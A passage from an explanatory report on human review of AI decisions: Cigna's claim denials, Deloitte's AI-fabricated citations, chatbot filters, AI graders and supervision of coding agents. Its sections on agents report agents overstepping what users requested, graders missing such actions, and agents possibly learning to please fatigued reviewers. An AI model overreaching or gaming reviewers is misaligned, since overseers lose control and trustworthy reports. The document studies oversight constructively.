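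The evidence on human bias is a strong argument against returning to unaided decisions, but it doesn't justify leaving 950 files unopened. An employer deciding whether to use AI should compare the whole new process with the one it would replace, on the same measures.

### The Cigna claims

In hiring, the recruiter concentrates on the people the software favours, but at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, staff handled the claims the software didn't approve. Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), compared the treatment on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. Cigna says it could approve matching claims automatically. The rest went to a company doctor, called a medical director, to sign the denial.

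In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening patients' files. Internal documents showed over 300,000 denials in two months of 2022. Doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in that time. At five minutes per claim, the 300,000 denials would have taken 25,000 hours, enough to occupy about 70 doctors full-time for the two months.

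Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the review takes place after treatment, so nobody is refused care. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. According to Cigna, medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

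PxDx may well be a fixed list rather than AI in the usual sense, but its reviewers face the same problem. A doctor who sees only two codes can confirm that they don't match, but can't judge whether the patient needed the test. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay for it. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although he needed the test to find out whether he had one. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and ruled that the test was justified.

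Properly reviewing a claim can cost more than denying it saves. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the usual way can cost a few hundred dollars. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, it expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim, which is less than the usual review would have cost. Before PxDx, Cigna often just paid such claims. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed the system, argues that Cigna had a right to deny these claims and that everyone benefits from lower costs. His argument is a reasonable case for automating denials if the list is accurate, but it also means that the doctor's signature adds little.

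### The litigation over PxDx

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that covered their treatment (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). But it let some of them proceed with a claim that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members. Under the plans, a medical director was to decide what was medically necessary. The court held that Cigna could not interpret this to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

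The court ruled before any trial, at a stage when it assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. No court has found that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds per claim. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) in August removed a third plaintiff, leaving two named plaintiffs. The parties proposed that the plaintiffs ask by 29 October 2026 to represent a wider class of patients, with arguments on that request continuing until March 2027 (*Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines*, 2026). The court had previously scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

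### Laws that require a clinician to decide

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer denies it on medical grounds. The plaintiffs in the California case rely on section 1367.01(e) of the state's Health and Safety Code, which allows only a licensed clinician competent to evaluate the clinical issues to deny care as medically unnecessary. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, an AI tool may not itself deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. An insurer that uses AI must ensure that the tool takes into account the patient's own clinical circumstances and doesn't rely solely on data about groups.

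These laws go further than most rules on automated decisions, which allow a machine to decide alone if the organisation provides safeguards. They resemble Ofqual's ban on AI as a sole marker, except that an insurer can still automate approvals. This exception makes more sense in insurance than in hiring, where jobs are limited. Approving one patient's claim doesn't require denying another's, so if a doctor reverses a denial, the insurer can pay the claim.

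The laws don't set a minimum time for a review, so an insurer could still try to comply with a quick signature. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would struggle to meet the state's requirement to be objective and flexible in each case.

### What a working review needs

Reviewers should examine a random sample of rejections. In the worked example, reading 100 of the 950 unopened applications would take a little over eight hours and probably turn up about three excellent applicants. Finding three would suggest that there are about 29 among the 950, although the true number could plausibly be from 6 to 80. Checking several vacancies would narrow this range. An insurer could review 300 randomly chosen denials in 25 hours, at five minutes each. If all 300 were correct, the error rate would probably be below 1%, but a 1% error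 rate across 300,000 denials would still mean 3,000 patients wrongly denied.

Appeals cannot replace reviewing a sample of decisions, because few customers appeal. According to PBS News Hour, American insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed about 0.2% of them. Cigna expected about 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial.

Reviewers of the sample need the full file, including the applicant's CV and answers, or the claimant's medical record and the doctor's reasons. They should reach their own decision before seeing the software's recommendation, and should not be the people who signed the original rejections. Van Terheyden's first appeal shows why access to records isn't enough if the reviewer applies the same faulty rule as the software.

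The deployer also has to compare outcomes between groups, at each step and among people with similar qualifications or medical needs. New York City already requires such a comparison for some hiring tools. Comparing only the final results can hide the cause of a disparity, as in the worked example, where the ranking disadvantaged women but the recruiter didn't. Reviewers don't need to know an applicant's race or gender for this. Jobindex hid gender from its recruiters, and the researchers compared the results using separate data. An employer could likewise give the data to an analyst who takes no part in hiring.

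Finally, reviewers need the authority to reverse a rejection while doing so can still help. An employer should hold the rejection emails and keep some interview places open until reviewers finish the sample. It should also tell reviewers what justifies an override, such as relevant experience that the software missed. A feeling that someone would "fit in" shouldn't count, because it lets the reviewer's own preferences back into the decision. If managers track speed, as Cigna did with monthly scorecards for its doctors, they should also track how many of each reviewer's rejections a second reader would reverse.

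## Reviewing AI-written documents, chatbot replies and agents' actions

A reviewer of job applications or insurance claims checks one decision against one file. Organisations also use AI to write reports, answer customers or students, and carry out tasks such as issuing refunds, and each use needs a different check. A report can contain hundreds of claims, each with its own source. A chatbot's reply reaches the customer or student before a reviewer could read it. An agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks, may have deleted a file or paid a bill before anyone sees the result.

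### Checking a document against its sources

A language model writes false sentences as fluently as true ones, so a reviewer who only asks whether a report sounds right will miss many errors. The reviewer has to open the sources. A cited work may not exist, the citation may get its details wrong, or the work may be real but not support the sentence. For a report with 60 citations, a reasonable procedure is:

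1. Freeze the text. If a person or an AI tool changes a passage later, its citations go through the check again.
2. List every citation in a table, next to the sentence it supports. Sixty citations may refer to only 45 different works.
3. Look up each work once, in a library catalogue, a journal's website or a court database. Compare the author, title, year and report number.
4. Open the cited page and copy the supporting passage into the table. If there isn't one, the citation fails. If nobody can get hold of the work, mark it "unchecked", not "accurate".
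5. Compare every quotation and number with the original.
6. Look for factual claims that have no citation, and find a source for them or delete them.
7. Repair each failure by starting from the sentence. Find evidence for it, or change it.
8. Have a second person repeat steps 3 to 5 for ten citations chosen at random. One serious failure sends the whole table back.

At three minutes per work and eight per citation, steps 3 to 5 take about ten hours. A reviewer who checked only ten citations would need much less time, but if six of the 60 were bad, the reviewer would miss all six about a third of the time. An AI tool can help find the relevant passage, as long as the reviewer then reads it in the source.

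### Deloitte Australia's report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system it uses to penalise jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. Deloitte delivered its final report, with 141 footnotes, on 4 July 2025. On 22 August a journalist asked about several cited works that didn't exist, according to emails released by DEWR (2025). Six footnotes cited the same invented book by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. She had published blog posts with similar titles, so even a reader who knew her work might have believed the book was real.

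Deloitte replied the same day that the errors were only in the footnotes and reference list. Five days later, the journalist pointed out that the report also misspelt a judge's name and quoted the judge from two paragraphs that the court order doesn't contain.

Deloitte explained the cause in a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) later released. Just before issuing the report, the team had used ChatGPT and Deloitte's own AI platform to shorten a summary of the court case and to complete and format the citations. Staff had been trained to check AI output against source materials, but a review corrected only some of the errors.

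The missing check was step 4, which needed to be done for every citation after the AI last changed the text. DEWR's staff did a weaker check three days before delivery, clicking on links and listing the broken ones as formatting problems. That check could not expose the invented books and articles because they had no links.

DEWR then checked the citations one by one and marked 59 entries for review, 46 in the final report and the rest in a shorter companion document. Some had only trivial errors, such as a slightly wrong date. The checker caught a wrong report number in three footnotes but missed it in two others. Looking up each work only once avoids this inconsistency.

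Deloitte's first corrections show why a reviewer fixing a citation should start from the sentence it supports. The report had cited various pages of the invented book in six references. Deloitte replaced all six with one real chapter that Crawford co-wrote, and gave no page numbers. The journalist had also relayed an academic's complaint that a real article, cited under a wrong title, argued against the kind of system Deloitte was using it to support. Deloitte called this criticism misguided, and a reviewer would have to read both the article and the report to judge who is right.

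Deloitte delivered a corrected version on 26 September and said that its findings had not changed. DEWR's public notice, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025), mentions "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes", but Deloitte had also revised the summary of the court case. In a letter, DEWR (2025) asked Deloitte to return the last instalment of the fee and complained that the firm had never told it that AI caused the errors. Deloitte refunded A$97,587 of the A$440,000 contract, or about 22%, according to a press release from the Australian Greens party, *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). In October, the chief executive of Deloitte (2025) apologised and accepted that the firm had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes".

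### Chatbot replies

If a person had to approve every chatbot reply, customers would gain little over writing to a person directly, so most checking is automatic or happens after the reply is sent.

Automatic filters run just before a reply appears. Simple ones look for fixed patterns, such as a card number or a price that isn't on the price list. Others are AI models that estimate how likely a message is to contain abuse, a threat or a sign of self-harm, and the company chooses how high that estimate must be before the filter acts. A filter can block the reply, replace it with a standard message or pass the conversation to staff. These filters are poor at catching wrong facts. When Air Canada's chatbot described a refund rule that didn't exist, its reply contained nothing that a filter for abuse would detect. A company can reduce this risk by having the chatbot quote its policies word for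 word from an approved page, because a simple program can check that the quotation matches the page.

A handover rule determines when a member of staff takes over from a chatbot. Sensible triggers include a request for a person, a second failed answer to the same question, a complaint, and a refund above a set amount. The member of staff needs to see the whole conversation and have the authority to fix the problem. When nobody is on duty, the chatbot should take a message instead of continuing to answer. Judging a chatbot by how many conversations it finishes alone creates an incentive to make handover difficult, so managers should also track how many of those customers return with the same problem.

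Sampling finds errors that filters miss and customers don't report. A company with 50,000 conversations a month could read 300 at random to estimate the error rate, and another 100 about refunds and complaints, where errors cost more. Reading all 400 would take about 27 hours at four minutes each. Reviewers should read whole conversations, because a correct statement may answer a question the customer didn't ask. They should also compare replies with written policy, since customers may be satisfied with a wrong answer. Reading conversations also raises privacy concerns. On the German statistics course where tutors reviewed an AI learning assistant, the university told students in advance that tutors would read their conversations, and hid the students' names, according to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*.

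Messages flagged as harmful go into a moderation queue, where moderators decide whether to dismiss the flag, remove the message, block the user or get emergency help. If 400 flags arrive each day and the moderators clear 300, the backlog after a week is 700, and a new flag waits more than two days. That may be tolerable for an insult but not for a suicide threat, so the queue should rank flags by severity and urgency. The least serious flags may then never be reviewed. The company should set a maximum wait for them and hire enough moderators to meet it, or raise the filter's threshold so that it flags fewer messages.

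### AI graders

A deployer can have a second AI model grade output when there is too much for people to read. The grader receives the output and written criteria, and returns a score or a verdict. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a grader used on sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It rated each session from 0 to 10 for how much harm the agent had done, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

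Before relying on a grader, people have to calibrate it, much as they would test an AI marking system. Reviewers label a few hundred outputs as good or bad without seeing the grader's ratings. The deployer uses half of the labels to improve the criteria or move the threshold, and keeps the other half to test the result. The deployer has to repeat this process whenever the grader, the chatbot or the criteria change.

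Calibration also lets the deployer correct the grader's count. If the grader flags a share q of all outputs, catches a share h of the bad ones and wrongly flags a share f of the good ones, the true share of bad outputs is

p = (q − f) ÷ (h − f).

Suppose the grader flags 8% of replies, and in tests it catches 80% of bad replies and wrongly flags 4% of good ones. The true share of bad replies is then 0.04 ÷ 0.76, or about 5.3%. But if the 4% comes from a test on 300 good replies, the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 7%, and the true share of bad replies anywhere from about 1.5% to 7%. The deployer therefore needs a lot of labelled replies to estimate a low error rate precisely.

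Catching more bad outputs usually means more false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports this trade-off for a grader that checks an agent's actions before they run. The grader's fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of 52 real actions that went further than the user wanted. A second stage, which reasons about the flagged actions, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the grader identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented.

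This grader receives the user's requests and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which made it less accurate in tests. Graders can also share blind spots with the systems they grade, just as the models that marked British psychology essays shared them with each other. So a person should still read a random sample of the outputs the grader passes.

### Four ways to supervise an agent

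Suppose a university asks an agent to tell 300 students that their timetables have changed. A staff member could approve each email, or approve the agent's plan, including the text and the recipient list. The university could also limit the agent's permissions so that it can read timetables and email enrolled students but not edit records. Alternatively, someone could read the log afterwards to see what the agent sent.

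| Method | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each step | A few serious actions | With many requests, people stop reading them |
| Approve a plan | Checking that the agent has understood the task | The agent may depart from the plan |
| Limit permissions | Ruling out whole kinds of harm | An agent can still misuse what it has permission to do |
| Review logs afterwards | Reversible actions and recurring problems | Too late to prevent harm |

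People seem to examine plans more critically than single steps. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to take a particular action. Some of those rejections probably reflect taste rather than danger. Approving a plan is also not enough unless the agent must stop when it departs from the plan.

Limits on an agent's actions work only if they forbid something. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked less overreach than either step-by-step approval or an automated reviewer. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which returned the decision to them later, and people explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. An organisation should therefore have an administrator set the important limits, not leave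 them to whoever is using the agent.

Logs are useful only if someone reads them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, of whom only 20% said they logged or audited what their agents did.

### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many requests tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August it put the figure at 97%. These rates alone don't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless.

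Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. During a coding session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic grader blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the grader missed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 89.6%.

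The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic also published the result to support making the grader the default. Its data from real use also favor the grader, but less conclusively. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the grader. Users mostly chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

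Surveys suggest that real developers also approve actions without looking closely. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Reviewing code carefully can't replace checking actions, because a command that deletes data may leave no trace in the code. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Developers who compared the code line by line before and after the agent's changes were more careful about several risky types of action, perhaps because the comparison gave them something concrete to check.

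Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Both surveys rely on volunteers describing their own behaviour, so they probably overstate how careful people are. Salerno and colleagues warn software makers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue.

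### Sorting actions by reversibility and cost

Since attention runs out, an organisation should save it for the actions that matter most.

| | Low cost if wrong | High cost if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to reverse | Drafting a letter, editing a file with saved versions: let the agent act, and sample the logs | Changing prices on a website: approve the plan, and set an alarm for unusual results |
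| Hard to reverse | Sending a routine email: limit the recipients, and delay sending by a few minutes | Paying a supplier, deleting records, releasing final marks: a named person approves each action after seeing the evidence |

If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and a person spends 30 seconds on each request, the reviews take 100 minutes. If only five of the actions are both costly and hard to reverse, the person could review only those, spend ten minutes on each, and finish in half the time.

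The cost of an agent's mistakes depends on their number as well as their size. A mistaken refund of £20 hardly matters, but 5,000 of them cost £100,000, so the agent needs a daily limit as well as a limit per refund. Whether an action can be reversed also depends on the organisation. Deleting a record is much less serious if the system keeps a copy for 30 days. Adding a backup or a delay once may be cheaper than reviewing thousands of actions, and it also helps when a reviewer makes a mistake.

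Anthropic sorts actions in a similar way. Claude Code can read files and edit those in its project without asking, because people can inspect and undo the edits later. Most other actions go to the grader. If the grader blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to turn to a person.

### Whether more capable agents are harder to supervise

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that human intervention becomes less reliable as agents improve. It builds on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. A better system does more of the work, so its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is happening. The operator also has to intervene less often and so pays less attention. The failures that remain are rare and unfamiliar, and handling them requires the skills the operator has been losing. Agents make this worse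 by working faster than anyone can read. If developers then train agents on users' approvals, the agents may learn to produce whatever tired reviewers accept.

Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions with less scrutiny. But they surveyed developers at only one point in time, so their results can't show that using agents made anyone careless. Anthropic's experiment found that attention fell within a session, but it doesn't show that skill declines over years. Wu and colleagues also cite Claude Code records in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often, so these users may have changed how they supervise rather than stopped supervising.

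Harm can fall even when a reviewer catches a smaller share of errors, if the agent makes fewer of them. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 5% of tasks and its reviewer catches 60% of these errors, leaving uncaught errors in 2% of tasks. If a better agent makes a serious error in only 1% of tasks and the reviewer catches just 30%, uncaught errors remain in 0.7%. The organisation is better off unless it gives the new agent much more work or more dangerous work, as it quite likely will. With five times as many tasks, the total number of uncaught errors would rise by 75%.

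One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* replies that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. According to the paper, they would help, but a tired person may not read them.

Its remedies cover both the software and the job. Agents should finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, and automatic checks should handle anything that doesn't need judgement. Employers should schedule breaks, drop targets that reward fast approval, and avoid relying on an approver who benefits from saying yes. People should also regularly do some of the work without AI. For example, a lecturer could mark a few essays each term, and an accountant could reconcile one account by hand each month.

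The paper also suggests watching for reviewers whose decisions get faster while their approval rate stays the same, or who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. It acknowledges that this is workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge performance. The paper recommends combining several remedies but doesn't test them. Asking for fewer, more important approvals is probably the best place to start, because it reduces reviewers' work while most of the other remedies add to it.

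## Auditing the reviewers and correcting errors after release

An organisation that asks people for fewer, more important approvals still has to check whether they examine what they approve. Asking the reviewers isn't enough, because they don't know which errors they missed. Someone else has to check both that they follow the rules and that they catch errors. A recruiter may have the right training, open the whole file and spend five minutes on every applicant, and still miss most of the software's mistakes.

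In a compliance review of the human step, an auditor from outside the team might pick 30 decisions at random and check who made each one, whether that person had finished their training, what they had on screen, and whether they decided before the result took effect. If one decision in ten breaks a rule, a sample of 30 will include at least one violation about 96% of the time. The auditor should also sit beside a few reviewers and ask them to override an output, because a policy may give reviewers full authority while the software requires a manager's password for every change.

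### What the log must hold

An auditor can trace a decision only if there is a record from the time. For an essay that an AI system marked and a lecturer reviewed, the log might look like this:

| The log holds | Example | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's output and version | 58 out of 100; model and prompt in use since 3 March | Which other essays went through the same version |
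| What the reviewer saw | The essay, the mark scheme, then the AI's mark and comments | Whether the lecturer had the evidence, and in what order |
| Time spent | 7 minutes 10 seconds | Whether the lecturer could have read the essay |
| Decision | Changed to 64 | How often this lecturer overrides the AI |
| Reason | "Ignores the counter-argument on page 4" | Whether the reason is about this essay or is a stock phrase |
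| Later outcome | External examiner agreed; no appeal | Whether the decision held up |

The log should also identify the reviewer and record why the output reached them, because error rates in random samples and flagged cases are not directly comparable.

It is easy to forget to log the model version. If a provider changes its model without notice and the log contains only "AI mark: 58", the university can't tell which students the change affected. A university that doesn't trust its provider to announce changes can run the same 50 essays through the system every week and check whether the marks change.

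A 1,500-word essay takes about six minutes to read, so a lecturer who approved the mark after 40 seconds didn't read all of it. A long review time is weaker evidence that the lecturer did read it, because the essay may have stayed open over lunch. If managers enforce a minimum time, some reviewers will leave the window open until it passes, so it works better to treat a short time as a reason to look closer than as an offence.

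Once Article 26 of the EU AI Act applies, deployers of high-risk systems will have to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That can be too short for appeals. The Cigna patient with the vitamin D test won his case seven months after the test. Automatic logs may also leave out the reviewer's reasons, which the deployer then has to record separately. It makes sense to keep both the logs and the reasons until nobody can appeal. Both contain personal data about the reviewers and the students or applicants, so it also makes sense to limit who can read them.

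### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

The override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers change. It is easy to calculate from a log, and managers may be tempted to treat a low one as good news. Consider two invented companies that each review 10,000 AI outputs:

| | Accurate AI, careful reviewers | Inaccurate AI, careless reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 200 | 1,000 |
| Wrong outputs that reviewers correct | 180 | 180 |
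| Good outputs that reviewers spoil | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Errors after review | 40 | 840 |

Both companies have an override rate of 2%, but one releases 21 times as many errors as the other. With e for the share of outputs that are wrong, c for the share of those that reviewers correct and w for the share of good outputs they spoil, the override rate is

r = e × c + (1 − e) × w.

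The override rate alone isn't enough to work out all three unknowns. But if the deployer has a good estimate of e from a random sample, the override rate sets a ceiling on c of r ÷ e, because the second term can't be negative. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers override 1% of its outputs, they correct at most a fifth of the errors, even if every override was right. A high override rate is less informative, since the reviewers may be making good outputs worse.

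Comparing reviewers helps when the software assigns cases at random. If one recruiter overrides 2 recommendations in 1,000 and a colleague overrides 30 in 1,000, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The figures don't show which recruiter is right, so a third person has to reread some of each recruiter's cases. Setting a target for overrides, such as 5%, would be a mistake because reviewers would probably meet it partly by making trivial changes, such as lecturers moving borderline marks by a point.

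### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake placed among real cases to see whether reviewers catch it. An employer could take 50 old applications that several recruiters had independently judged worth an interview, remove the names, attach a recommendation to reject each one, and mix them into the normal work over several weeks. Reviewers should know that tests happen but not which applications are tests. The employer also needs to include some correct rejections to measure false alarms.

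Such a test easily separates the two companies in the table. Of 50 errors, the careful reviewers, who correct 90%, would catch about 45, and the careless reviewers, who correct 18%, would catch about nine. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 79% and 96% for reviewers who catch 45, and between 10% and 31% for those who catch nine.

A middling result is harder to interpret. Suppose the recruiters catch 35 of the 50, or 70%. A standard formula for the 95% interval is

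[p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n),

where p is the share caught (0.7), n is the number of seeded errors (50) and z is 1.96. The result is 0.686 ± 0.123, so the true rate is probably between about 56% and 81%. These recruiters are clearly not rubber-stamping, but the employer can't tell whether they meet a target of 75%. It certainly can't rank them individually. If five recruiters got ten seeded errors each, one who caught seven could have a true rate anywhere from 40% to 89%. An estimate within five percentage points either way takes about 320 seeded errors.

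The catch rate also gives an estimate of how many real errors the reviewers missed. If the same recruiters corrected 140 real mistakes during the test, there were probably about 140 ÷ 0.7 = 200 in total, so they missed about 60. Using the interval above, they could have missed from about 33 to 110.

This calculation assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as seeded ones, but they may be harder, because people tend to invent obvious mistakes. Real AI mistakes work better, but the employer only has the ones somebody noticed. Seeding can also make reviewers more alert, since people catch more errors when errors are common. Adding 50 seeded errors in a month with 50 real ones would double the error rate, so it is better to seed sparingly and treat the measured catch rate as somewhat optimistic.

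Exam scorers often take a different kind of test before they start. According to the Massachusetts education department's page *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, scorers must accurately score a "qualifying pack" of answers, and they get two chances to pass. Passing shows that they can apply the scale when they know they are being tested, while seeded errors measure whether they still apply it after 200 essays. Anthropic also used a seeded error when it planted a dangerous command among its testers' approval requests.

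### What the standards ask for

Two general standards cover this kind of checking. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and outside bodies can certify that an organisation meets it. It requires the organisation to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, monitor the systems, audit its own management of them at planned intervals and correct what fails. The AI Risk Management Framework, also from 2023, is a voluntary framework from NIST, the American standards agency. It groups the work under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. It recommends that organisations define, assess and document human oversight, and that their plans for monitoring a system after launch include ways to appeal and override its decisions.

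Neither sets a minimum catch rate, so a company buying an AI service from a certified supplier should still ask how many errors were seeded and how many of them the supplier's reviewers caught.

### The audit of New York City's hiring law

A compliance review can itself be done carelessly, as happened in New York City. Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool in hiring or promotion decisions unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that an independent auditor must compare the tool's selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity. Fines go up to $1,500 per violation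 per day.

Human review partly determines whether the law applies. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion people reached on other grounds. It doesn't cover an employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several. Another employer might claim the same when its recruiters simply follow the score, and only records of their decisions would show the difference.

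The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the first two years and called the enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had examined the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same set and found at least 17 potential problems. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. DCWP had a formal workbook for such reviews and could have asked the city's technology office for help, but made little use of either.

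DCWP found the 32 companies in publications from Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed companies with published bias audits, so the sample was not random. A company that broke the law by publishing no audit would not have been listed, which meant the check could not find this most basic violation.

The Comptroller's staff also made test calls to 311, the city's public hotline, with complaints about hiring tools. Three quarters of the calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was advised to complain to the employer. The calls worked much like seeded errors because the auditors knew where each one should have gone.

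DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. But complaints can be rare either because employers are obeying the law or because complaints are getting lost, and the test calls suggest that many were lost. DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including clearer instructions for complainants and more technical advice. It declined to research why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. That research would have been the best way to check its claim about compliance.

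DCWP has changed since the audit. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a new commissioner from the Federal Trade Commission, a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The extra staff may solve the shortage of resources that DCWP complained about, but they will also have to use the workbook.

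### The wrong essay scores in Massachusetts

In mid-July 2025, a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell, Massachusetts, found a scoring problem that the state's own checks had missed. The teacher compared some pupils' essays with their preliminary scores on the state test, MCAS, and thought the scores were wrong. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, reread three of the essays. Two seemed to be off by one and two points. The third had scored 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, a Boston.com report, says the state then traced the problem to a "temporary technical issue" that had affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, across 145 districts. The report puts this at one or two students per district, but those figures average nearly ten essays per district. The state's testing contractor, Cognia, rescored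 the affected essays.

People were already checking the automated scores. In grade 10, a computer and a person each score every essay. In grades 3 to 8, the computer scores every essay and people also score 10% of them. The Lowell essay was scored out of 7, the scale for grades 3 to 5, so it fell under the 10% check. If all 1,400 essays were in grades 3 to 8, a random 10% sample would have included about 140 of them. The chance of missing all 1,400 is 0.9 to the power of 1,400, or effectively zero.

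The state's description of the fault doesn't explain why these checks missed it. Staff may have drawn the sample before the fault began or from unaffected batches, rather than at random across the whole scoring period. Or the engine may have scored the essays correctly, with the error occurring later, when the scores were transferred to the results. People comparing their own scores with the engine's would then have seen nothing unusual.

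Alternatively, scorers may have read about 140 of the faulty essays and scored them correctly, but the state or Cognia was watching only the overall rate of agreement. Suppose people checked 75,000 essays and normally differed from the engine by two points or more on 5% of them, or 3,750. Another 140 would raise the rate to 5.2%, which nobody would notice in a daily report. Crocker-Roberge suggested that checking 10% may not be enough. If this explanation is right, a larger sample would not have helped much, because checking 20% would have doubled both the essays checked and the disagreements, leaving the rate at 5.2%.

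A rule about individual essays would have worked better. If a person gives a 6 to an essay that the engine gave a 0, someone should find out why the same day, regardless of the average. According to Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*, New Jersey had a similar rule from around 2016. A person and a computer scored each essay, and a second person read it if the two scores differed greatly. Someone also has to compare a few final reports with the essays to catch errors introduced after scoring. The Lowell teacher did this, and also knew what the pupils could write.

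The teacher could do this because Massachusetts sends preliminary results to districts and gives them time to report problems before the scores become final. After Lowell reported its three essays, the state looked for others with the same fault.

### Why Texas's appeals don't give an error rate

Texas school districts can ask for a person to rescore a pupil's written answers on the STAAR test. The number of requests has grown quickly, and a large share of the rescored tests receive higher scores.

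| Tests that schools sent back | Number | Came back higher |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2024 | More than 4,600 | About 44% |
| Dallas, 2025 | 5,420 | 35% |
| Dallas, 2025, third grade only | About 450 | 85% |
| Alpine, a small district, 2025 | 79 | About 37% |
| All of Texas, 2025, by late July | About 21,600 | 28% |
| All of Texas, 2026 | 64,489 | About 21% |

The 2024 Dallas figure comes from Government Technology (the News-Journal reports 43%). The other figures up to 2025 come from the News-Journal, and the 2026 figures come from Menchaca. The state counts 2,758 requests on reading tests in spring 2024, fewer than Dallas alone says it sent that year, so the two are probably counting different things.

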